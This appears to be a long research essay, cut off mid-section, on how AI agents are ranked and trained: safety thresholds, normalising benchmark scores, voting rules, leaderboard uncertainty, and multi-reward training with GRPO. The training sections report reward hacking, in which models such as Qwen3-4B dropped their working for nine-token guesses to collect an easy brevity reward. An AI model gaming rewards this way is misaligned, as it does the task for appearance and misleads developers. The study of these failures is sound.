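A strict threshold treats a model just short of a dangerous capability differently from one just past it, even though the first is nearly as dangerous. In practice, people can act before a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it was strengthening its monitoring and security. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after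 the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs and that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework.

Another objection is that thresholds encourage developers to build agents that only just meet them. Suppose again that a developer can build an agent with any success rate x and a safety of 1 − x². If buyers require a safety of at least 0.5 and then choose by success rate, the developer's best agent has a success rate of about 0.71 and a safety of exactly 0.5. Every developer facing this trade-off has the same reason to aim for the minimum. Test error makes this worse, because an agent slightly below the threshold will sometimes pass. If a developer tests five versions and each has an independent 40% chance of passing, there is a 92% chance that at least one will pass.

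For a dangerous capability the incentive is reversed. If crossing the threshold requires expensive safeguards, a developer has a reason to find that its model is just below it. The decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 do not fit this pattern, since both companies acted before they had established that a current model was over the threshold. But these decisions are too few to rule the pattern out, and both companies write and revise their own thresholds.

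An evaluator can reduce bunching by combining a threshold with a weighted sum, so that safety above the threshold still adds to the score. If the four agents need a safety of at least 0.3 and the weights are 0.8 on success and 0.2 on safety, the threshold removes A, and B wins with a score of 0.50. But the combination reduces bunching only if the weight on safety is large enough. With these weights, the developer who can trade success for safety would still stop at a safety of exactly 0.3. With equal weights, the same developer's best agent would have a success rate of 0.5 and a safety of 0.75.

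## How should scores from different tasks be put on one scale?

A weight only has meaning relative to the unit of its feature. If cost in dollars has a weight of −0.1, an evaluator who switches to cents has to change the weight to −0.001, or cost will count for a hundred times as much. This is easy to overlook with benchmarks, because their scores are often reported as bare numbers in unrelated units.

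### Normalisation sets weights

Evaluators usually deal with different units by normalising. They subtract some number a from every score on a task and divide by another number b, as developers also do with separate rewards in training. For two tasks, the weighted sum becomes

S = w₁(x₁ − a₁)/b₁ + w₂(x₂ − a₂)/b₂

The numbers a₁ and a₂ shift every agent's score by the same amount, so they don't affect the ranking. One raw point on task 1 now adds w₁/b₁ to an agent's score, so choosing the divisor b₁ affects the ranking in the same way as choosing the weight w₁.

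Min-max scaling divides by the gap between the best and worst scores on a task, so the best agent gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Suppose agent X scores 60 on task 1 and 50 on task 2, agent Y scores 50 and 58, and a third agent scores 40 on both. With equal weights:

X: ½(20/20) + ½(10/18) = 0.78

Y: ½(10/20) + ½(18/18) = 0.75

X wins. Now suppose the third agent scores 0 on task 1 instead of 40:

X: ½(60/60) + ½(10/18) = 0.78

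Y: ½(50/60) + ½(18/18) = 0.92

Y wins, although neither X nor Y has changed and the third agent is last on both tasks in either case. The third agent's failure widened the range on task 1 from 20 points to 60, so each point on that task counts a third as much as before.

Other divisors behave differently. AgentBench, a test of language models as agents, weights each task by the reciprocal of its mean score.

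| Divisor for each task | Winner if the third agent has (40, 40) | Winner if it has (0, 40) |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw scores) | X | X |
| Range (min-max) | X | Y |
| Standard deviation | X | Y |
| Mean score (AgentBench) | X | X, by a larger margin |

With AgentBench's method, the third agent's failure lowers the mean on task 1, so each point on that task counts for more.

Organisers can prevent these reversals by fixing the endpoints of each scale in advance, for instance at the scores of random play and a skilled person. The choice of endpoints still determines how much each task counts. With endpoints of 0 and 100 on both tasks, X beats Y by 0.55 to 0.54, but Y wins if the top of the scale for task 2 is lowered to 60.

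Even percentages from different tasks may not be comparable. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) point out that one task may be easier to improve on than another, and an average then rewards developers for working on the easier one. Grades from human judges may not be comparable either. In *Grading in Groups*, Morreau argues that combined grades often fail to reflect the graders' opinion unless everyone is known to use the same thresholds.

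### Tasks as voters

A voting rule needs no common unit because it uses only the order of the agents on each task. It treats each task's ranking as a vote and combines the votes. Under pairwise majority, one agent beats another if it ranks higher on more tasks, and an agent that beats every other agent is called a Condorcet winner. The Borda count instead gives each agent points for its position on each task and adds them up. X and Y tie under both rules, whatever the third agent scores on task 1, because each ranks above the other on one task and the third agent is last on both.

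*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) proposes Voting-as-Evaluation, a framework that turns each task's scores into a ranking of the agents and combines the rankings with one of nine voting rules. Some of these rules always put a Condorcet winner first if there is one. Others guarantee that an agent that wins on each of two separate sets of tasks also wins on the combined set, but no deterministic rule can guarantee both.

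Lanctot and colleagues favour a rule called maximal lotteries, which guarantees both by giving each agent a probability. It treats the choice between agents as a two-player game. Each player names an agent, and the first player's payoff is the number of tasks on which their agent ranks higher minus the number on which it ranks lower. The rule returns probabilities that, on average, do not lose to any other way of choosing. If three agents beat each other in a circle by equal margins, each gets a probability of one third. A Condorcet winner gets a probability of 1.

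The choice of method made little difference to the winner in two comparisons. When Lanctot and colleagues applied the nine rules to eight game-playing agents on 54 Atari games, every rule ranked Rainbow first, as did Elo. On AgentBench's results for 25 language models on eight tasks, GPT-4 came first under every voting rule and under the benchmark's own weighted score.

The contrast was sharper with Nash averaging, which sets task weights by treating evaluation as a game against an opponent who picks the tasks. On raw Atari scores, it would put all the weight on skiing, where every agent scores below −10,000. After normalisation, it used only four of the 54 games and produced a four-way tie.

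Elo can rank another agent above the Condorcet winner. Suppose two tasks rank three agents in the order K, L, M and three tasks rank them M, K, L. M is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others on three of the five tasks. But K beats L on every task, so K wins seven of its ten comparisons while M wins six, and Elo puts K first. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because K never comes last, although M is the better choice for most of the tasks.

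Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, give a rating method meant to put M first. It chooses a rating θ for each agent to minimise

Σ N(a, b) · σ((θ_b − θ_a)/τ)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of agents, N(a, b) is the number of tasks that rank a above b, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and τ sets its steepness. Each task adds almost nothing for a pair that the ratings put in the same order, and almost 1 for a pair that they put in the opposite order. The method therefore approximates the ranking with the fewest disagreements. In the example, the order M, K, L disagrees with the tasks on four pairs and K, M, L on five. If there is a Condorcet winner, the best ratings within a fixed range put it first, but the usual search method, gradient descent, may not find them. On real voting data, it put the Condorcet winner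 first in at least 92% of cases with up to 500 alternatives, and in 56% of cases with more.

Both papers tested predictions on the board game Diplomacy, using 31,049 games among 52,958 people. Each game has seven players, which makes 21 pairs to put in order. The 2023 test included a voting rule called Copeland, which counts how many rivals each player beats by majority. Copeland predicted the order significantly better than Elo, while the Borda count did worse. In the 2025 test, which divided the games slightly differently, Copeland and Elo both got 8.34 pairs wrong per game. Soft Condorcet Optimization got 8.10 wrong, and a variant with a different loss function got 8.05 wrong.

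That improvement is only about one pair in a hundred, and it is slightly overstated because the two lower figures are the minimums of test-error curves that later rose. The variant with the lowest error also ranks K first in the example above, as Elo does, so the guarantee about Condorcet winners does not explain its low error. These results support using the method to predict games from sparse records, but they are weak evidence that it would choose better AI agents.

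### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Voting can fail to pick a best agent, as an example from Zhang and Hardt shows. Agents T, U and V are ranked on nine tasks. The order is T, U, V on four tasks; U, V, T on three; and V, T, U on two. By majority, T beats U six to three, U beats V seven to two, and V beats T five to four, so the results form a cycle and no agent is best.

The organisers could instead count wins over all rivals, which gives the same order as the Borda count. T and U then tie with ten wins each, and V has seven. Now a fourth agent, W, enters and ranks below U on every task. It also ranks below T on the six tasks where T beats U, and above T on the other three. U now has 19 wins and T has 16, so the tie is broken in U's favour, although no task has changed its order of T, U and V. (Zhang and Hardt's paper gives T 17 wins, a slip that doesn't affect the order.)

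In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every voting rule has some fault of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists five conditions, here stated for tasks and agents:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Ordering: the result is a complete ranking without cycles.
- Weak Pareto: if every task ranks one agent above another, so does the result.
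- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two agents in the result depends only on how each task orders those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no single task always decides the result.

With two or more tasks and at least three agents, no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority does not always produce an ordering, and ranking agents by their number of wins violates independence.

The theorem does not show that a particular set of rankings will cause trouble. For example, majority rule gives a consistent result if an odd number of rankings are single-peaked, which means that the agents can be placed along a line so that, in each ranking, they fall steadily lower on either side of the top one. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such structure in language models' results on exam questions in 57 subjects, using measures such as accuracy, running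 time and output length as the voters. A search for cycles found at least one in 51 subjects. But across all the combinations of models and measures tested, majority rule gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. The figure was 100% with three measures of accuracy, and 81% with one measure of accuracy plus time and length.

Arrow's theorem does not apply to a weighted sum, because the sum uses more than rankings. On raw scores, X averages 55 and Y averages 54. If Y had scored 70 on task 2 instead of 58, it would beat X with an average of 60, although each task would still rank the two agents as before. This violates Arrow's independence condition. But if the scales are fixed, the comparison still depends only on X's and Y's own scores, so adding a third agent cannot reverse it. The economist Amartya Sen similarly argued from the theorem that good social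 decisions need richer information than rankings.

A weighted sum works only if the scores are comparable across tasks. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) discusses a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya about features measured on separate scales. Suppose the overall ranking must stay the same when someone changes the unit of only one feature. Under conditions much like Arrow's, plus a rule against sudden jumps, a single feature then decides the entire ranking.

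Hedden and Nebel respond that the theorem rests on too restrictive a view of how measurement limits aggregation. In practice, an evaluator can attach units to the weights, though someone must still judge what the weights should be. A weight of 0.1 points per dollar expresses the same judgement as 0.001 points per cent, so changing the unit and the weight together does not change the ranking.

### What rankings and scores each lose

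Rankings discard the size of differences between scores. If one agent scores 71, 71 and 30 on three tasks and another scores 70 on all three, the first wins under majority rule by two tasks to one, even though the second has the higher average, 70 to 57. For a buyer who needs all three tasks done, the average gives the better ranking.

Zhang and Hardt measured how unstable benchmarks can be, using seven that average scores and eleven that count wins. They compared each benchmark's instability with its diversity, meaning how much the ranking of the models differs from task to task.

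For the averages, they replaced some of the correct answers in each task's answer key with random ones. This shrinks every gap between models on the task by the same factor, so it affects the overall ranking in the same way as lowering the task's weight. The largest change in ranking they could find by varying this noise correlated at 0.96 with diversity. This fits the earlier finding that weights matter little when features agree. On the diverse OpenLLM leaderboard, at least one model could move about 45 places out of 100 even when at least half of each task's answers were left unchanged.

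For the benchmarks that count wins, Zhang and Hardt ranked the top fifth of the models, then searched for the weaker models that would disrupt that ranking most if added. The size of the disruption had a correlation of 0.61 with diversity, and on more than half of the benchmarks some model could move at least half the length of the ranking. Both experiments were designed to find the worst case, so they do not show how much an ordinary new release would change a leaderboard.

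Gordienko and colleagues ranked models on a history test by their average position on accuracy, time and output length. Adding Llama-2, the least accurate model, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude's rank for time but not GPT-3.5's. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

Adding tasks can change a ranking whether it is based on average scores or on voting across tasks. A near copy of a coding task gives coding extra weight in an average and a second vote under a voting rule. Voting rules therefore have weights too, usually one vote per task, and organisers still have to decide which tasks to include.

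It makes sense to use the scores themselves if their units are meaningful and the evaluator can defend a rate of exchange between them. If the units are arbitrary, a majority comparison is easier to defend, though it does not always produce a full ranking. Gordienko and colleagues suggest first checking whether the majority results form a consistent order, then whether one model beats all the others. If neither is true, they shortlist the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and choose from that group according to the application's priorities. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine learning tests, 40 gave a consistent order, 21 more had a model that beat all the others, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist.

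### How reliable is first place?

Even on a perfect scale, benchmark scores contain measurement error. If an agent solves 79% of 500 tasks, its score has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a lead of one or two tasks is very weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, compared the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software problems from 12 code repositories. Huang gave each repository equal weight and checked, for each of the 45 pairs of agents, whether the 95% interval for the difference in scores excluded zero and whether the difference was at least two points. Only five pairs had a stable winner. The result for one other pair depended on the weighting, and the remaining 39 were too close or too uncertain to call. When Huang widened the intervals to account for testing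 45 pairs at once, no pair had a clear winner.

The weighting contributes to this result because, when every repository counts equally, a few problems from a small repository can have a large influence, which tends to widen the intervals. But the top raw scores were also close. Two agents tied at 79.2%, and the agent that came first under equal weighting had 78.8%, a difference of two problems.

Other leaderboards separate their agents better. On the Open Agent leaderboard, all 66 pairs among the top 12 had a stable winner, though the published data were too coarse to estimate error from individual tasks. Rankings can also depend on who marks the tasks. In a set of web tasks that Huang examined, human experts' marks put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while a language model's marks put GPT-4o first, a disagreement that running more tasks would not settle.

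First place also tends to come with an inflated score. Suppose three agents each have a true success rate of 70%, and a test measures each at 65% or 75% with equal chance. The highest measurement is 75% unless all three come out at 65%, which happens one time in eight. Its average is therefore

⅞ × 75 + ⅛ × 65 = 73.75

The winner looks 3.75 points better than it is, although each measurement is right on average. This is the winner's curse, named for auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. With ten such agents, the highest measurement is almost always 75%. A developer who submits ten equally good versions of one agent and publishes the best result gets the same advantage.

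The wrong agent may also win. If one of the three has a true rate of 72% and a measured rate of either 67% or 77%, it comes first only 62.5% of the time. It wins whenever its measured rate is 77%, but at 67% it wins only if both rivals are measured at 65%.

A buyer who must choose now should still take the agent with the highest score if the agents are otherwise alike and their tests were equally accurate. If some agents were tested on fewer tasks, their scores vary more, and they are more likely to come first by luck. An agent tested on 50 tasks has about three times the standard error of one tested on 500. To find out how good the winner is, the buyer can test it again on new tasks. In the example with three equal agents, the second score would average 70%, because the luck that put the winner first does not carry over.

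## What goes wrong when a model is trained on a weighted sum of rewards?

Luck in testing can rank the wrong agent first, but training on a score changes the agents themselves. Developers often train language models on a weighted sum of several rewards, such as rewards for correctness, the required format and brevity.

The best-known failure is a reward that measures the wrong thing. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys such cases, including models that write needlessly long answers because their graders tended to prefer length. Two papers from autumn 2026 describe a different failure, in which every reward measures something the developer wants but the model still gets worse at its main task because of how the rewards combine.

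### How GRPO turns a sum into an update

Both papers mainly use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method that compares a model's answers with one another. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. The program computes the weighted sum r for each answer and turns it into an advantage:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

It then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If correctness is the only reward and two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight have the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

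GRPO adds the rewards before normalising, so a reward that varies a lot between answers can outweigh one that varies little. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, a reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98.

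A small Llama model was trained to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English.

Adding the rewards before computing advantages also discards information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. If one answer earns neither reward, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one or both.

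Both papers propose normalising each reward within the group before adding them. An answer that earns both rewards then has twice the advantage of an answer that earns one. GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, also normalises the total across a larger batch of prompts, while MO-GRPO does not. In the translation test, MO-GRPO raised accuracy to 0.66 and readability to 0.69. A language model judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for GRPO's. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into programs, describes the same problem and fix, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO to train a search agent.

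Even with separate normalisation, a reward that is much easier to earn than the others can dominate training. If none of the eight answers is correct, only the other rewards affect the update. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on maths with rewards for correctness and length, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO. Correctness fell at first, then recovered better under GDPO.

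*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying the weights later still. Its method computes an update for each objective, limits the size of that update, and only then applies the weights. In simulated control tasks, adding the weighted objectives before the update cancelled 60–65% of the total advantage. Some cancellation is appropriate, because an action can be good for one objective and equally bad for another. Without the size limits and separate normalisation, weighting early or late would give the same update, so the benefit of late weighting must come from those two steps.

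### An easy reward and a hard one

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) use a small mathematical model to study what happens when one reward is easier to earn than another. For example, if the rewards are for correctness and brevity, a language model given a question can make a brief guess, attempt a full solution, or do something that earns neither reward.

A brief guess always earns the brevity reward and is also correct with probability q. A full attempt earns both rewards with the same probability q. Otherwise, it misses the brevity reward and is correct with probability p.

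If the rewards count equally, earning either one alone is worth some amount m. With chance q, the two behaviours earn the same. The rest of the time, the guess earns m for certain and the attempt earns m with chance p. On average, the guess is therefore ahead by

(1 − q)(1 − p)m

which is positive unless p or q is 1. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then converges on the guess, even if the model starts out making mostly full attempts. Dividing by the standard deviation does not prevent this, because within a group a higher reward never brings a lower advantage. The theorem covers every rule that treats the two rewards alike, values one reward above none, and never lowers an answer's score for earning another.

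In one of their calculations, p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, so a full attempt is correct 91% of the time. The model starts with 45% full attempts and 5% guesses. Training makes full attempts more common at first, but guesses later overtake them and reach 99% after 10,235 updates. For a developer who values correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, always guessing is worth 0.19, compared with 0.83 for always attempting a full solution.

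The theorem describes average updates in a model with two yes-or-no rewards and three behaviours, where the easy reward never fails. It covers only the eventual outcome, and for some values of p and q the guess takes over only after about a million updates, far more than in an ordinary training run. The theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, which keeps the full attempts if q rises from 0.1 to 0.2 in the calculation above. Convergence on the guess also isn't a mistake if brevity matters as much as correctness, because the guess is then the better behaviour.

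### Which weights protect the harder reward?

Now let correctness have weight w_P and brevity have weight w_A. The cases that earn both rewards still cancel out, so the full attempt has the higher expected reward only if

p · w_P > w_A

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, p has to be above 1/9, or about 11%. If p is 5%, correctness has to count for more than 20 times as much as brevity. If p is 50%, it only has to count for more than twice as much. The right weights therefore change as the model learns and differ between easy and hard questions.

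Giving brevity a tiny weight can fail as a safeguard under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards can cancel the weight. Suppose that none of eight answers is correct and four are brief. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, the rewards are 0.1 for the brief answers and 0 for the others. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A weight of 0.001 gives the same advantages.

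Li and colleagues calculated how much this matters when no answer can be both correct and brief. At p = 0.7, GRPO settles on full attempts as long as brevity has less than 88% of the weight of correctness. At p = 0.3, the limit is 21% if the model starts with mostly full attempts. If it starts with mostly guesses, even a weight one thousandth as large is too much. The simple condition on p is exact for Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division.

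### What happened to Qwen3-4B

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on hard maths problems for 500 steps. One reward was for a correct final answer and the other for using fewer than 200 tokens. They measured pass@4, the chance that at least one of four answers is correct. Gating, in the last row of the table, gives the brevity reward only to correct answers. The last two columns are weighted sums of the share of correct answers and the share of brief ones.

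| Training reward | pass@4 | Correct | Brief | Average tokens | Score at 0.5 / 0.5 | Score at 0.9 / 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.076 | 5% | 1% | 497 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 50% | 20% | 310 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Sum, equal weights | 0.220 | 21% | 100% | 9 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Sum, weights 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.213 | 20% | 100% | 9 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Gating | 0.581 | 44% | 71% | 175 | 0.57 | 0.46 |

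With both sums, the model learned to answer without showing any working. The resulting models still did better than the untrained model, whose answers often ran close to the 512-token limit, but much worse than the model trained on correctness alone.

With equal weights, the bare answers have the highest score in the table, so training raised the score it was supposed to raise, and the problem is the weights. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the bare answers produced by training on the weighted sum score only 0.28 on that same sum, while the model trained on correctness alone scores 0.47.

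The condition on p suggests why. At the start, only about 5% of answers were correct, so a full attempt could expect about 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 in reward for correctness, less than the 0.1 available for brevity. At a success rate of 50%, the expected reward for correctness would have been 0.45, but the model stopped writing full solutions before it reached that rate. Weights that were suitable for comparing finished models were therefore unsuitable for training this one from its starting point.

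The failure also occurred in programming. When Li and colleagues added a reward for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, pass@4 fell from 0.459 to 0.350 over training, whereas training on correctness alone raised it to 0.593. The failure was milder in Qwen3-30B, a larger model, where the share of correct answers ended at 58% with the brevity reward and 71% with correctness alone.

They also tried a deliberately flawed reward for negative answers. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, training did not make Qwen3-4B favor negative answers, but it made the smaller Qwen3-1.7B give them almost every time. Whether a given weight is safe can therefore depend on the model.

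### Making one reward depend on another

Gating changes the form of the reward instead of its weights. If r_P is 1 for a correct answer and r_A is 1 for a brief one, the gated reward is

r_P(1 + λr_A)/(1 + λ)

Li and colleagues set λ to 1, so a wrong answer earns 0, a correct long answer 0.5, and a correct brief answer 1. Brevity can no longer make up for a wrong answer. In their mathematical model, GRPO then converges on full attempts whenever p is above 0 and q is below 1. In the experiment, gating brought pass@4 close to the level reached by training on correctness alone, with answers 44% shorter.

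The formula expands to a weighted sum with one term for correct answers and another for answers that are both correct and brief, so brevity alone is not rewarded. Adding the share of runs that were both successful and safe, to tell agent E from agent F, is the same kind of repair. But the gate has to leave some reward for correct long answers. When Li and colleagues rewarded only answers that were both correct and brief, pass@4 was 0.219, about the same as when the rewards were added.

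Someone also has to decide which reward acts as the gate. Li and colleagues train the model briefly on each reward alone and choose the one that changes it least. They reason that a reward with an easy shortcut will pull the model far from its usual behaviour. This method selected correctness in all their tests, although they note that a small change does not guarantee that a reward matches what the developer wants.

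Liu and colleagues had earlier compared gating with lower weights, using a 7-billion-parameter model and a limit of 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit. Gating the length reward on correctness had a clearer effect. With GDPO, gating raised accuracy on AIME, a hard maths competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before training, the model had 55.4% accuracy and exceeded the limit 86% of the time.

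Verma's practitioner's book *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent trained on a sum of five terms: rewards for correctness and for support from the retrieved text, and penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and invalid commands. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers in separate tests fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent later collapsed, and doubling the maximum answer length did not prevent a second collapse.

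Verma stopped this by multiplying the other four terms by a factor that rises smoothly from 0 for a wrong answer to 0.73 for a fully correct one. Training on correctness alone had also failed, because the agent began to search excessively, so the extra terms were useful.

However, this gate also removes the penalties from wrong answers, which could be dangerous if it is applied to a safety reward. If the penalty for exposing customers' data applies only when an agent completes its task, an agent that fails gets the same reward whether or not it exposed the data. A developer could avoid this by leaving the safety penalty outside the gate, or by making the reward for success depend on safety.

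### Setting a minimum instead of a weight

Another way to keep an easy reward from dominating training is to require only a certain amount of it. Li and colleagues tested a rule that maximises correctness while requiring at least half the answers to be brief. Their method raises the weight on brevity when too few answers are brief and lowers it otherwise.

Once more than half of Qwen3-4B's answers were brief, the weight on brevity fell to zero within about twenty steps. Correctness was then the only reward, but the model still ended with nine-token answers and a pass@4 of 0.222, probably because it wrote too few full solutions for the correctness reward to reinforce. Two Llama models were less affected. They kept more than 60% of their answers correct, compared with 77% for training on correctness alone.

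### Weights that change during training

If the right weights change as the model learns, a program could adjust them during training. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by training Qwen3-4B on maths with rewards for accuracy, format and length.

The model was first trained with fixed, equal weights on accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Format and length together gained about 0.70 and accuracy lost about 0.17, so the sum would have fallen only if accuracy had more than four times the weight of each of the other two rewards.

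Their adaptive method gives a reward more weight if its average is below the others, its values vary a lot relative to that average, or it has stopped improving. It multiplies these three signals and rescales the results. Suppose all three rewards are yes-or-no and none is changing, and accuracy averages 0.1 while the other two average 0.95. The method's default settings then give accuracy 96% of the weight.

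The table gives the average results on three maths tests, from 0 to 100.

| | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

The model trained with adaptive weights dominates the untrained one, and the model trained with fixed weights does not. But the fixed-weights model ranks higher on the unweighted average of accuracy, format and length. If format and length get equal weight, the adaptive-weights model ranks higher only when accuracy gets more than about 51% of the total. Most people who train a model on maths would probably give accuracy that much weight, but the equal weights did not reflect that priority.

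Using fixed weights that counted accuracy twice as much as each of the other rewards helped only partly. Accuracy ended at 45.9, still below its level before training. When the adaptive method used the same ratio as a lasting preference, accuracy was 60.2, about the same as without that preference.

The benefit of adaptive weights varied. On questions that required cited sources, Qwen3-4B scored higher with adaptive weights than with fixed weights on both correctness (43.7 versus 38.4) and citations (74.6 versus 63.7). On open-ended requests, where the rewards for helpfulness, correctness and coherence were highly correlated, the overall scores were 79.5 with adaptive weights and 78.9 with fixed weights. Fixed weights didn't always reduce accuracy. They raised DeepSeek-Math-7B's accuracy from 8.5 to 15.9, and adaptive weights raised it to 18.6.

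### Several reward models for the same quality

Some qualities, such as helpfulness, have no automatic test, so developers train a reward model to predict people's judgements. To guard against its mistakes, they can train several and combine their scores. They may take the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show how all three relate to one formula:

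R = −β ln(average of e^(−r/β))

Here r is the score from each reward model, and β sets the degree of caution. R is close to the mean score when β is very large and close to the lowest score when β is near 0. In between, R is roughly mean − variance/(2β), which is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution.

Suppose eight reward models score an answer 0.9 and two score it 0.1, for a mean of 0.74. With β = 0.1, the full formula gives 0.26 and the variance-penalized score is 0.17. With β = 0.05, the full formula gives 0.18, but the variance-penalized score is −0.40, which is lower than any of the ten scores.

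The mean works best if the models' errors tend to cancel out. Using the lowest score protects against an answer that most of the models score too highly, but it ignores the other scores. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier work in which the lowest score did worse than the mean because the group of models was too small or their scores were too correlated. None of the three rules helps when all the models' scores are wrong in the same way.

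These rules suit cases where several rewards estimate the same quality, so that disagreement between them is a sign of error. Correctness and brevity are different qualities, and a long correct answer should score high on the first and low on the second. Taking the lower of those two rewards gave Qwen3-4B a pass@4 of 0.219.

### Which reward comes first?

Each remedy makes its own assumption about which reward, or which reward model, matters most.

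| Remedy | What it treats as most important |
|---|---|
| Fixed weights | The reward with the largest weight, although GRPO can override this |
| GDPO and MO-GRPO | No reward, unless the developer adds weights after normalising |
| Adaptive weights | The reward that is low, unstable or no longer improving |
| Gating | The reward that the others depend on |
| Constraint | The reward with a minimum until it reaches that minimum, then the other |
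| Mean of several reward models | No model, because all count equally |
| Lowest of several reward models | The model that gives the answer its lowest score |

Li and colleagues argue that developers need to put one reward first and make the others depend on it. Yuan and colleagues argue that the weights can stay equal in principle if they adapt during training. In Yuan and colleagues' maths experiment, the most neglected reward was also the most important, but the same method would have moved weight towards a minor reward if that had been the hardest to earn.

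The papers also disagree on whether normalising each reward separately helps. Li and colleagues found that MO-GRPO, with a pass@4 of 0.217, did no better than simple addition. Yuan and colleagues found that changing from GRPO to GDPO, with equal fixed weights, raised average accuracy from 37.5 to 52.5, and adaptive weights raised it further to 57.2. Only GDPO normalises a second time, but differences between the tasks may explain more of the disagreement. Qwen3-4B started with about 5% correct answers in one study and 56% on the tests in the other, and Li and colleagues set a much tighter length target.

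Neither paper tests the other's remedy. Adaptive weights would probably do worse on the harder problems. If no answer in a group is correct and brevity is the only other reward, changing the weights has no effect on the advantages GRPO computes. Gating would give every answer in that group 0, so the model would not learn to be brief and wrong on that question, but it would not learn anything else from it either. Verma recommends raising the success rate on such tasks before adding a gate, by training on worked examples, giving partial credit or starting with easier questions.

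## Can a fixed score steer an agent that works to raise it?

Qwen3-4B's nine-token answers did not even maximise the weighted sum that produced them. A more capable agent, or a better training method, would come closer to the highest possible score. The evaluator then has to find a score that is highest for the behaviour they want.

### When a weighted sum is enough

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, study this problem for any agent that tries to score well, such as a student, a restaurant or a program. The agent has a limited budget of effort to divide among m actions. If it spends x₁ on the first action, x₂ on the second and so on, feature i takes the value

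Fᵢ = fᵢ(a₁ᵢx₁ + a₂ᵢx₂ + … + aₘᵢxₘ)

Here aⱼᵢ is how much a unit of effort on action j contributes to feature i, and fᵢ is an increasing function with constant or diminishing returns. The evaluator sees only the features and chooses a rule that turns them into a score. The rule must be monotone, meaning that increasing a feature never lowers the score and there is always at least one feature whose increase would raise it.

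Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any monotone score makes a particular division of effort optimal, then a weighted sum with non-negative weights does too. An efficient algorithm finds suitable weights or shows that there are none.

Their main example is a class graded on a test and homework. A student can cheat on the test, copy homework from the internet, or study, which helps with both. Suppose returns are constant, the test has weight w, and homework has weight 1 − w.

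| One unit of effort on | Adds to test | Adds to homework | Adds to final grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 | 3w |
| Studying | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 3 | 3(1 − w) |

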